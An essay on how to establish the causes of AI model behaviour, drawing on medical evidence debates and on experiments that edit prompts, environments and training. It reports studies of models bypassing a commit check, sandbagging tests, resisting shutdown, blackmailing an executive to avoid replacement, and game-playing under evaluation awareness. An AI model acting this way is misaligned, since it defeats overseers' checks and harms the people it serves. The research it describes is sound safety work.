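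Howick argues that the body is so complicated that researchers rarely identify every mechanism a treatment sets off, and that they find it hard to predict how a known mechanism will respond when they interfere with it. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Doctors prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed bound to save lives. By one estimate, the drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War.

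Howick still thinks doctors can rely on a mechanism if there are no obvious gaps between the treatment and the outcome that patients care about, and if the doctors have allowed for chance and for interactions between mechanisms. His example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, that presses on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a wider windpipe lets a person breathe more easily. Clinical studies had also shown that radiotherapy is generally safe. Researchers nevertheless ran a trial, which found that radiotherapy improves breathing, but Howick doubts that the trial was necessary.

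Few explanations of language models are as complete as the one for goitres, and even a successful attribution graph has gaps. If an engineer inferred from such a graph that some change would stop the deletions, she would be in the same position as the doctors who prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs. She would have a reason to run the experiment, but she would still need to run it.

Williamson replies to Howick that the thesis asks for evidence that a mechanism exists, and that a trial can provide it. A mechanism must exist if there are enough good trials, their results agree, the effect is large, and nothing else can explain it. Howick responds that the trials are then providing all the evidence. The two hardly differ in practice about excellent trials, but they disagree about how common such trials are, because Williamson thinks medical evidence very rarely meets all the conditions.

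### London's argument from aspirin and lithium

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London applied these lessons to AI in medicine. He was writing about systems that classify scans or predict a patient's risk, not about language models.

London starts from the reasons people want explanations. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold, and others can use her explanation to check her decisions and hold her responsible. Critics of opaque medical AI want something similar from any system that advises a doctor. London answers that engineers can give such explanations because they know nearly all the relevant causes, whereas doctors often don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

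When knowledge is this patchy, a convincing theory can do more harm than having none. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Thousands of women had the operation before clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among participants at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed the disease and died more often than those who did not.

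London concludes that in medicine a careful test often deserves more trust than the theory meant to explain its result, so a hospital should not reject the more accurate of two AI systems merely because nobody can explain it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless its defenders can show that patients gain something in return. He would have hospitals use a system only for the tasks it has been tested on, as they use a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to look for the circumstances in which it fails, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking it after release.

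The conclusion does not follow directly from the examples. The claim that aspirin relieves pain is about the effect of an intervention, whereas an accurate prediction shows only that the system's outputs match the facts, which is the lowest of Pearl's three levels. London recognises this difference and discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It had learned from hospital records, and hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual treatment, but a doctor who took it as a reason to keep them out of intensive care could have killed them.

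London proposes using the network only for the kind of prediction that someone has tested, and treating who needs intensive care as a separate, causal question. A causal claim goes beyond tested accuracy and needs an experiment to support it. Aspirin and lithium, which London uses to defend accuracy scores, are better precedents for causal accounts.

### Two replies to London

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but they deny that accuracy alone determines which system to prefer. A system can beat doctors in testing and still not help patients, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with its advice. People often stop following an algorithm after they see it make even a small mistake, and they are more likely to reject one they find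 opaque. Patients might therefore do better with a less accurate system that their doctors understand.

This is a serious objection to choosing systems by accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London's full proposal, which includes trials that measure patient outcomes. If one group of hospitals uses the system and another does not, the difference in patients' health will include the effect of doctors ignoring its advice. Such a trial can establish whether introducing the system helps, even if no one understands the network.

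Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her case is strongest for structured data, such as tables of test results. This is little help to the coding company, because nobody has built a fully interpretable model that writes software as well as a large language model.

Another critic responds to the lithium example by arguing that a doctor may not know how the drug works but does know why she chose it for this patient. She can point to the patient's unstable moods, the drug's success rate in trials, and the participants' ages. If an opaque system had recommended the drug, she could not say which facts about the patient had mattered. The patient could not question the choice and might be less willing to tolerate the side effects. This critic would let doctors use opaque systems if they can confirm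 the advice independently, or if the patient is so ill that he or she has little to lose.

He wants a contrastive explanation, such as "I would not have prescribed this if you were much older". Investigators can test such a counterfactual without examining the network's internals, by changing only the patient's age in the system's input and seeing whether the recommendation changes. His objection is therefore strong against an accuracy score alone, but much weaker against a tested causal account.

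### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In some ways it is easier to establish causes in a language model than in a patient. A developer can run the same model, with identical weights, on the same task with and without a sentence as often as she likes, whereas nobody can both give Ann an aspirin and withhold it during the same headache. With 1,000 runs of each kind, deletion rates of 11% and 3% would differ by 8 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be roughly 2 points, which is precise enough for most decisions.

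Control groups also carry far less risk of harm in AI testing than in medicine. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply their blood with oxygen, and a machine can add the oxygen outside the body. Early studies suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers then ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary, since doctors already understood how the machine worked and the effect was so large. AI developers rarely face that dilemma, because a model can delete files in an isolated copy of a program without hurting anyone. They therefore have less excuse than doctors for relying on logs or a plausible story instead of a controlled experiment.

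AI research compares less favourably with medicine in how long its results last. Human bodies change so slowly that a good trial of aspirin can guide doctors for generations. Developers replace their models every few months, and each new model has different weights and often different training. Applying a finding about last spring's model to its replacement is therefore more like applying a finding about rats to humans. The finding may carry over, as it did with benzo[a]pyrene, or it may depend on a peculiarity of the old model, as the d-limonene finding depended on a peculiarity of rats.

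Customers also use a model for tasks its developers did not test, much as doctors treat patients whom the trials left out. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers can hide from patients which pill they are taking, but similar blinding would not stop a model from reacting to the artificial setting, which is the same in both arms of an experiment. The measured effect might then occur in the laboratory but not outside it.

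### What a missing mechanism costs

Developers can account for some of these differences without knowing the mechanism. Suppose half the tasks in the experiment were hard, and removing the sentence helped only with those. A customer whose tasks are mostly easy will see a much smaller benefit, and the engineers can calculate its size in advance. The numbers below are invented.

| Tasks | Deletions with the sentence | Deletions without it | Reduction |
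|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Easy | 2% | 2% | None |
| Experiment (half hard) | 11% | 3% | 8 points |
| Customer (one in ten hard) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 points |

The calculation works only because somebody recorded how hard each task was. If the effect also depends on the programming language and every task in the experiment used the same one, the forecast for a customer who uses another may be badly wrong, and nobody could tell from the data. An engineer who knew how the sentence leads to deletions would have a better idea of which differences to record.

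The company can repeat its experiment on a new model version before release, so it doesn't have to assume that the old result still holds. Toxicologists, by contrast, extrapolate from rats because they cannot run the experiment on people.

Repetition doesn't help with conditions the developer can't reproduce, such as an attack nobody has invented yet or a situation the model can distinguish from every test. Under such conditions, a well-understood mechanism would give the strongest reason to expect the effect to hold. Without one, engineers must rely on weaker grounds like those Williamson lists for species. They might argue that the new model descends from the old one, or that the same change has worked on a dozen unrelated models. Both arguments have some force, but a developer can change a model's behaviour in one round of training, much faster than evolution usually changes a species.

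Knowing the mechanism might also help the engineers find better remedies. The experiment shows that removing the sentence helps, but not whether rewording it would help as much and leave the assistant with a clearer task. The engineers can find that out by testing each wording, which takes longer but doesn't depend on having the right theory.

The original finding still holds for the model and tasks in the experiment, but a customer who uses the coding assistant outside that scope has much less reason to expect a deletion rate of 3%. Oh (2024) similarly argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that approximate explanations of the models scientists use for prediction can be justified if researchers state their limits and test them. Oh excludes generative models, which include language models, from this argument.

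## Experiments that change the prompt or the environment

Anyone who can prompt a model can also edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. Both the developer and outside researchers can therefore run these experiments, and a small team can try several ideas in a day. Much of what researchers know about why current models misbehave comes from such experiments.

### From one bad run to an estimated effect

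Suppose the coding company's engineers have saved the task on which the assistant deleted a customer's tests. Before they see any results, they should decide what counts as a deletion. For example, they need to decide whether to count rewriting a test so that it always passes, which does the same damage without removing anything. They then run the original task many times, each time on a fresh copy of the files, to measure the baseline deletion rate.

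Next they read some of the runs, including the chain of thought (the reasoning text that many models write before they act), and list possible causes. The cause might be the sentence "make all tests pass", or it might be that the tests looked out of date. For each possible cause, they make one edit that should change the deletion rate only if they are right, such as removing the sentence or adding a note that the tests are current. They run the edited task as many times as the original, count deletions by the same definition, and subtract one rate from the other. The difference estimates the edit's effect for this model on this task.

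The engineers can also edit what the model encounters as it works. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) describes software by Cherep and colleagues that rewrites web pages before they reach a shopping agent, a model that shops on a user's behalf. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, such as a price or a rating, so they could trace the agent's choices to that change. They found that leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every attribute they tested.

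*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) controls more of the setting. A program generates fictional names, dates and relationships and writes them into 19 to 29 short documents, some helpful, some misleading and some irrelevant. Because the facts are fictional, a model cannot easily answer from memory, and the researchers know which answer is correct. They keep the question and the documents the same and vary only the order of the search results, the record of work already done, or the hypothesis the agent starts with. If the agent's answers then change, the cause cannot be a harder question or a missing document.

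### Sampling error

If n₀ runs of the original task give a rate p₀, and n₁ runs of the edited task give a rate p₁, the estimated effect with its 95% interval is roughly

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁]

With 30 runs of each version and rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between versions is about plus or minus 25 percentage points. So an edit that appears to cut a behaviour from 60% to 40% may have cut it by 45 points or had no effect. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs. An interval of plus or minus 10 points needs about 190 runs of each version, and plus or minus 5 points needs about 770.

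Rarer behaviours have narrower intervals, but the effects are usually smaller too. If the assistant's true deletion rates are 11% with the suspect sentence and 3% without it, 30 runs of each version will typically produce three deletions with the sentence and one without it. The margin of error is then about 13 points, which is larger than the 8-point effect the engineers are looking for.

If a behaviour does not occur in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without the behaviour are therefore compatible with a rate of about 10%.

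Running the same task more times also does not make up for having few tasks. If the engineers reran Tuesday's job a thousand times, they would learn the deletion rate for that job precisely, but very little about the rate for anyone else's job.

The formula assumes that each run is labelled correctly. Researchers usually have another language model, known as a judge, do the labelling. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) shows that a judge can mislabel runs even in a well-designed experiment. The paper describes three versions of a simulated office, each one step harder than the last. In the easiest version, a note spells out the harmful action. The middle version leaves out the note, so the model has to work out the action from the same messages. In the hardest version, the model also has to find and open the messages itself. The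 researchers checked ten of the judge's labels in each version and agreed with 9 in the easiest, 6 in the middle and 10 in the hardest.

If a judge misses a fraction a of the bad runs and wrongly flags a fraction b of the good ones, at the same rates in both versions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − a − b. With 20% errors of each kind, a true difference of 50 points shrinks to 30. Unequal error rates between versions are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Agreement on only six of ten checks could be bad luck, since the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but that range also makes ten checks too few to establish that a judge is reliable.

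### Model forensics

An engineer who catches a model doing something alarming may want to know why the model did it, as well as which sentence triggered it. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was trying to make the program faster, a filter that asks a human before any deletion will probably be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it may find a way around the filter. Some researchers call telling such cases apart "model forensics".

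*Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models do something concerning in six simulated settings. The researchers read the chain of thought for ideas about the cause, though they accept that it does not always reveal what drove the behaviour. They then test those ideas, mostly by editing the prompt or the environment. Nobody can look up the true reason, so their standard of evidence is that several independent experiments support the same conclusion.

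In one setting, the researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a small task in a software library. It had to install a check that runs whenever someone saves a change to the project, then add one marker file and save it to the project. The check looks for type errors, which are places where a program uses the wrong kind of data. The library was already full of them, so the check blocked the model's own change. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which its instructions did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. The researchers often found remarks in its chain of thought that fixing everything would be a lot of work.

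Those remarks suggested laziness, by which the researchers mean a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. If laziness was the cause, fewer errors should mean fewer workarounds. The researchers varied the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly as the number went down. A rival explanation was that the model mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. To test this, the researchers described the situation and asked the model what someone in it ought to do. If the rival explanation were right, the model should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors, but it never did.

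It was still unclear whether the model was knowingly acting against the user's wishes. Singh and colleagues reasoned that if it was, it would try to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss any workaround, and a broad one, which would expose it. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work, but the researchers never saw this pattern.

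Singh and colleagues call this result an absence of evidence because a guilty model could still have passed. It might have recognised the review as a test, failed to understand that the narrow option would protect it, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up. The finding about laziness is stronger because the researchers predicted that changing the amount of work would change the behaviour, and it did. In the concealment test, the predicted behaviour did not appear, which could also happen if the test were badly designed. One remedy is a positive control, in which researchers give the same choice to a model deliberately trained to hide its workarounds. If that model chose the narrow review, Kimi's failure to do so would be much stronger evidence against concealment.

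Agreement between experiments is stronger evidence when the experiments are more independent. Suppose each of three experiments has a 20% chance of wrongly pointing to laziness. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three mislead the researchers is less than 1%. If the same problem would cause all three errors, such as the model treating the whole setting as a puzzle, the chance is still 20%.

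### Causes hidden behind other causes

In another case, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, so the material was responsible. They then edited the prompt and the files to find out which aspects of the material mattered.

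| Edit | Disclosure rate (65% before the edit) |
|---|---|
| Take out the ethical problem | 35% |
| Remove a sentence saying the workflow is automated and rarely checked | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Add an assessment that the operations are legal | 56% |
| Warn that disclosure would probably destroy the company | 57% |
| Move the client from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Combine several of the main edits | about 3% |

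The ethical problem was the largest single cause, but disclosure nearly disappeared only when the researchers removed several causes together.

Moving the client to Sweden cut the disclosure rate from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose, including signs that the email misrepresented the business. In this table, where those reasons were still present, changing the country lowered the rate by only 6 points, which was within sampling error. The model had apparently been able to rely on the other reasons instead, much as backup genes take over when biologists switch a gene off. Testing every combination of factors would reveal such hidden causes, but the number of runs grows quickly. Six factors that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, or 12,800 runs at 200 runs per combination.

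Singh and Kroiz also varied who would receive the email. The model disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs and to new investors in 65%, but to a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and the company's landlords in 11%. They conclude that the model was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information, since a model that wanted public accountability would have told the reporter and the regulator more often. The result counts against the explanation that the model simply wanted to expose wrongdoing. But changing the recipient also changes how relevant the information is and whether leaving it out amounts to fraud. A model that had only learned what people normally disclose to investors and landlords might produce a similar pattern.

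### The dispute about shutdown

The best-known disagreement over this kind of evidence concerns models that avoid being switched off. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve easy maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message told the model that running the command again would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tried this on thirteen leading models, counting a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

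Many readers took Palisade's early shutdown results as a sign of a survival drive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. The reasoning often expressed confusion about which instruction took priority, because the user had asked the model to finish the problems and shutdown would prevent that. It also often raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

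| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message, with no earlier warning | 7% |
| Earlier warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Earlier warning that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one and its own copy will be wiped | 100% |
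| Shutdown request only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately ran the shutdown command. The DeepMind team counted everything else as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early, so the other 93% of runs did not necessarily involve sabotage. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful resistance. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and in a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. The DeepMind team concluded that the setting gives little evidence of self-preservation, though it does not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

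Palisade had meanwhile run its own experiments with clearer instructions. It varied the wording and placed the instructions in either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, but resistance did not disappear. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own setting and found it less effective than the team's. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some leading systems and some situations.

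The two sets of results are compatible. Both groups found that a model's willingness to shut down depends heavily on how the request is worded. The DeepMind team counts this as evidence against a strong drive, because a strong drive should not give way to a change of wording. Palisade's point is more worrying for a company that operates an agent, because the company cannot know in advance whether its own wording will work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the trials give some support to the idea that leading systems can resist shutdown. It objects that no model in the trials had to cause serious harm to stay on, and that most results for the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

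### What a successful instruction proves

An instruction that ends a model's resistance to shutdown might have resolved a confusion, or it might have overridden a preference the model still has. Its success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the instruction could work in either case. Similarly, a "no parking" sign can empty a street because drivers had been unsure of the rules, or because they wanted to park but chose to obey the sign.

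The experiment shows that, in this setting, the lack of a clear priority caused the models to resist and supplying one made them comply. An operator can use this finding without knowing the models' motive. It is weaker evidence about other settings, where an instruction that resolves a confusion and one that overrides a preference might have different effects.

Separating the two explanations requires an experiment for which they predict different results. The last row of the table is a better test than the clarified instructions, because a model that resists in order to keep running has as much reason to resist after the maths as during it, while one that resists only to finish the maths has no reason left. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time. The threat to wipe the model is a weaker test, because compliance was already at 100% and could not rise, and a slight preference for survival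 might not have been enough to lower it. Even a small effect might have shown up if the team had added the same threat to the version with 84% compliance.

A critic of the DeepMind analysis argued that the clarified instructions missed the main point. Researchers have long worried that models will resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal, a pattern they call instrumental convergence. On this view, a model that resists shutdown so it can finish its maths problems fits the prediction, even without a separate drive to survive. The critic thought the clarified instructions showed only that today's models prioritise explicit orders over finishing the task. Developers can't write an order for every harmful shortcut a more capable model might find, and the critic expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this instrumental reasoning.

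A member of the DeepMind team replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model adopts whatever goal its prompt contains, its developers can also put limits in the prompt and tell the model that those limits take priority. If training has given the model its own goal that persists across tasks, such limits may fail. The disagreement is therefore about whether a general limit would hold in situations nobody foresaw. The critic predicted that telling the models to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance, and the DeepMind researcher agreed, because the situation was so strange that a model could not tell what the user intended. This is a considerable concession, since a general limit is most useful in strange situations.

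### One deleted sentence in the blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic published a scenario in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. The instructions told the model to analyse its situation and consider what that situation meant for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

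Even with only 30 runs of each version, the margin of error on this 68-point drop would have been about 19 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the two sets of runs were otherwise alike, the formula for single cases, 1 − 1/RR, also implies that the instruction made the difference in at least 79% of the runs in which the model blackmailed someone.

The original result still has value after the deletion. Without the sentence prompting it to reflect on its goals, the model blackmailed the executive in 18% of runs, which would be an intolerable rate in a real office. Anthropic had also tested versions in which the model had no explicit goal and its replacement had the same aims, and most models still chose blackmail. The sentence was a powerful cause in this scenario, but other causes also contributed.

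It is also unclear what the sentence contributed. The request that the model think about its situation could have raised the rate, as could the implication that a threat to its goals was important. Researchers could test these separately by replacing the sentence with one that only requests reflection, and then with one that only mentions goals.

*From 8B to frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder, under five sets of instructions that ranged from explicit safety rules to outright permission. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely removed the behaviour from their latest models. The 86% and 18% therefore describe an older model and are a poor guide to its successors. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but has since found other concerning behaviour by testing a wide range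 of simulated workplaces.

### Edits that change several things at once

An edit to a prompt rarely changes only one thing. Kroiz and Singh give an example in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. The researchers told DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, that they wanted to see whether it could be deployed. It then read a file saying that models scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would not be deployed and would have some of their knowledge removed. R1 could score close to 100%, but it deliberately scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-preservation. Its reasoning suggested instead that it thought the researchers wanted a low score, because they had mentioned deployment and a low score would allow it.

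The researchers made this reading less likely by removing the sentence about deployment, lengthening the file, and moving the rule to a list of past changes, with a note that models would not see the rule but that it still applied. The share of runs with low scores fell to 4.2% in R1, and from 31.6% to zero in OpenAI's o3. Kroiz and Singh conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour.

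The edits removed the behaviour, but they made the task clearer and the threat less conspicuous. A model that had been scoring low to avoid losing its knowledge might have overlooked a rule at the bottom of a long file, or given it little weight. A cleaner edit would leave the threat where it was and add only a sentence saying that the researchers wanted the highest possible score. If the low scores still disappeared, confusion would be a much better explanation.

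The shutdown experiment has a milder version of the problem. The DeepMind team clarified the instructions to establish the priority, but also told Gemini to keep running the command, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining the procedure.

Extra text can also signal to a model that it is being observed. In one task, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by copying known answers into its solution. When the researchers made it state after each turn whether it risked doing so, it stopped cheating. They inferred that it had shown poor judgement rather than an intention to cheat. But a model that cheats only when unobserved would also have stopped, because a demand for regular statements suggests that somebody is reading them.

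To find out which part of an edit matters, researchers can test each change separately and all of them together, along with a control edit of the same length that is unrelated to the hypothesis. Automated investigators, which are models that propose and run such edits, reduce the work this takes.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a clean edit shows its effect only in the setting tested, and models often notice that the setting is artificial. In one version of the blackmail test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test or real. According to a researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded it was a test.

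The comparison shows only an association, so it doesn't establish that tests underestimate the danger. The researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written in its chain of thought, according to Simon Willison's quotation from Anthropic's report. They didn't control which runs the model would take for real. Something else, such as a line of reasoning that took the threat seriously from the start, might have led the model both to judge the scenario real and to blackmail someone.

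Evaluation awareness can also raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. Researchers have found Gemini models that recognised which misdeed a test was looking for and committed it on purpose, apparently because they thought the exercise called for it. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models for sabotage in simulated coding and research work. They found misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of runs and attributed many cases to excessive role-playing and goal-seeking. When they made the settings more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour, sabotage usually fell to almost zero. A developer who knows only that a model has recognised a test therefore can't tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

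Singh and Kroiz distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that also works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. They regard the first as less serious, because a model that doesn't know what the researchers are looking for has no obvious way to game the result. In their email experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned in fewer than 10% of runs that it might be in a test. The researchers left those runs out of their analysis, although the disclosure rate was almost the same as in the other runs.

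Leaving these runs out could bias a comparison, because an edit that makes a prompt look more artificial also changes which runs drop out. The possible bias here is too small to explain a fall to 35%. If a tenth of the runs were missing and the rest had a disclosure rate of 65%, the rate for all runs would be between 58.5% and 68.5%. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody can find those runs by reading the chain of thought.

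An edit to the prompt or environment may change a model's behaviour by making the setting look more or less like a test. Researchers can make the same edit in settings that differ in realism and see whether the effect stays the same size. If the behaviour has already occurred in ordinary use, they can rerun the real task with one thing changed, as long as somebody saved the messages and files the model was working with.

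## Experiments that change the training

To find out why a model tends to behave in a certain way, developers retrain it with one part of the training removed, added or reworded, and compare the result with a model trained the original way. They sometimes look for such causes after release too, as OpenAI did when it traced its models' "goblin" language to a reward.

### Comparing two recipes

Suppose the coding company suspects that the reward for passing tests taught its assistant to delete them. The engineers take the copy of the model saved just before reward training and train two new models from it on the same tasks, one with the original reward and one with a reward that is identical except that the model earns nothing if it has altered a test. They then give both models fresh tasks and compare how often each deletes tests. If they had skipped reward training for the second model, it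 would also have had less practice at programming, which might have changed the deletion rate by itself.

Training also involves chance. The software shuffles the examples and sets some starting values at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Two models trained from the same recipe with different seeds can behave differently. A thousand runs of one retrained model are therefore weak evidence about the recipe, just as reruns of one task are weak evidence about other tasks. The engineers need to train several models from each recipe, using different seeds.

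Retraining a large model from the beginning costs so much that most researchers change only the fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on perhaps a few thousand examples.

### The recipe as an explanation

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the only compact explanation of a network may be its architecture, learning rule and training data. A programmer can use under 100 lines of code to define a network that recognises objects, and other people can understand that code. But nobody can say how the trained network's millions of weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

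The argument depends on what can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. Recognising objects is more like Go, because it requires many separate facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts can't be derived from a general principle. A network that performs as well as a person has to store such facts, so a description short enough to understand will leave out much of what makes the network work.

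A training recipe is a short explanation only when someone can summarise the data, for example as "ordinary web text, then 6,000 examples of insecure code". ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has more than a million images, and *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset an undeniably non-compact part of any such explanation. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could convey a dataset by reading it out.

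A complete recipe also accounts equally for everything the network does, so the coding company cannot tell from it which ingredient led to the deletions. Lillicrap and Kording's stronger point is that, in practice, people who know the recipe can change it and make predictions. Researchers can test both claims by altering a recipe, then checking whether the behaviour changes and whether anyone correctly predicted how.

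### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, which researchers described in 2013, have probably resisted explanation longer than any other behaviour of neural networks. Someone changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. The same change often causes other networks to mislabel the photograph, even ones with a different architecture.

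Many researchers treated these errors as accidental results of high-dimensional geometry or chance patterns in the training set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different cause. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the correct label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with obvious features such as ears and tails.

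In the simplest case the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f is a number computed from the image x. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

To test whether networks rely on non-robust features, which are useful but not robust, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset with few other useful features. For example, they changed a picture of a dog just enough that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". Almost every label in the new dataset looks wrong to a person. They trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

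| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards a fixed wrong class (every dog becomes a cat) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The bottom row is the most convincing because a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned the wrong answer for every class. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns that people cannot see. Gabriel Goh found that, with random classes, a network could still get a small amount of accuracy from visible shapes.

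In a reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network that already resisted attack. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly resistant classifier. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance, so the rebuilding alone did not explain the improvement.

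Ilyas and colleagues had established a cause, but nobody could say what the faint patterns were or how a network computed them. They did not claim it was the only cause, and cited adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examined the non-robust features under other kinds of training and found them much less useful to networks that learned without labels, which suggests that they are partly a by-product of training classifiers.

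The main remedy is older than this explanation. In adversarial training, developers search for the worst permitted change to each training image and train on the changed version. If L is the loss, the error score that training reduces, they look for weights θ that achieve

min_θ E[max_δ L(θ; x + δ, y)]

This only partly solves the problem. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best CIFAR-10 classifier still mislabelled about a quarter of the test images under attack. Developers also have to choose in advance which image changes to train against, and a classifier may be no safer against changes they left out.

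### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The users had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

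The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for bringing out interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the effect. In another control, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The misalignment almost disappeared, so the effect of the same code depended on whether it looked like a betrayal of the user.

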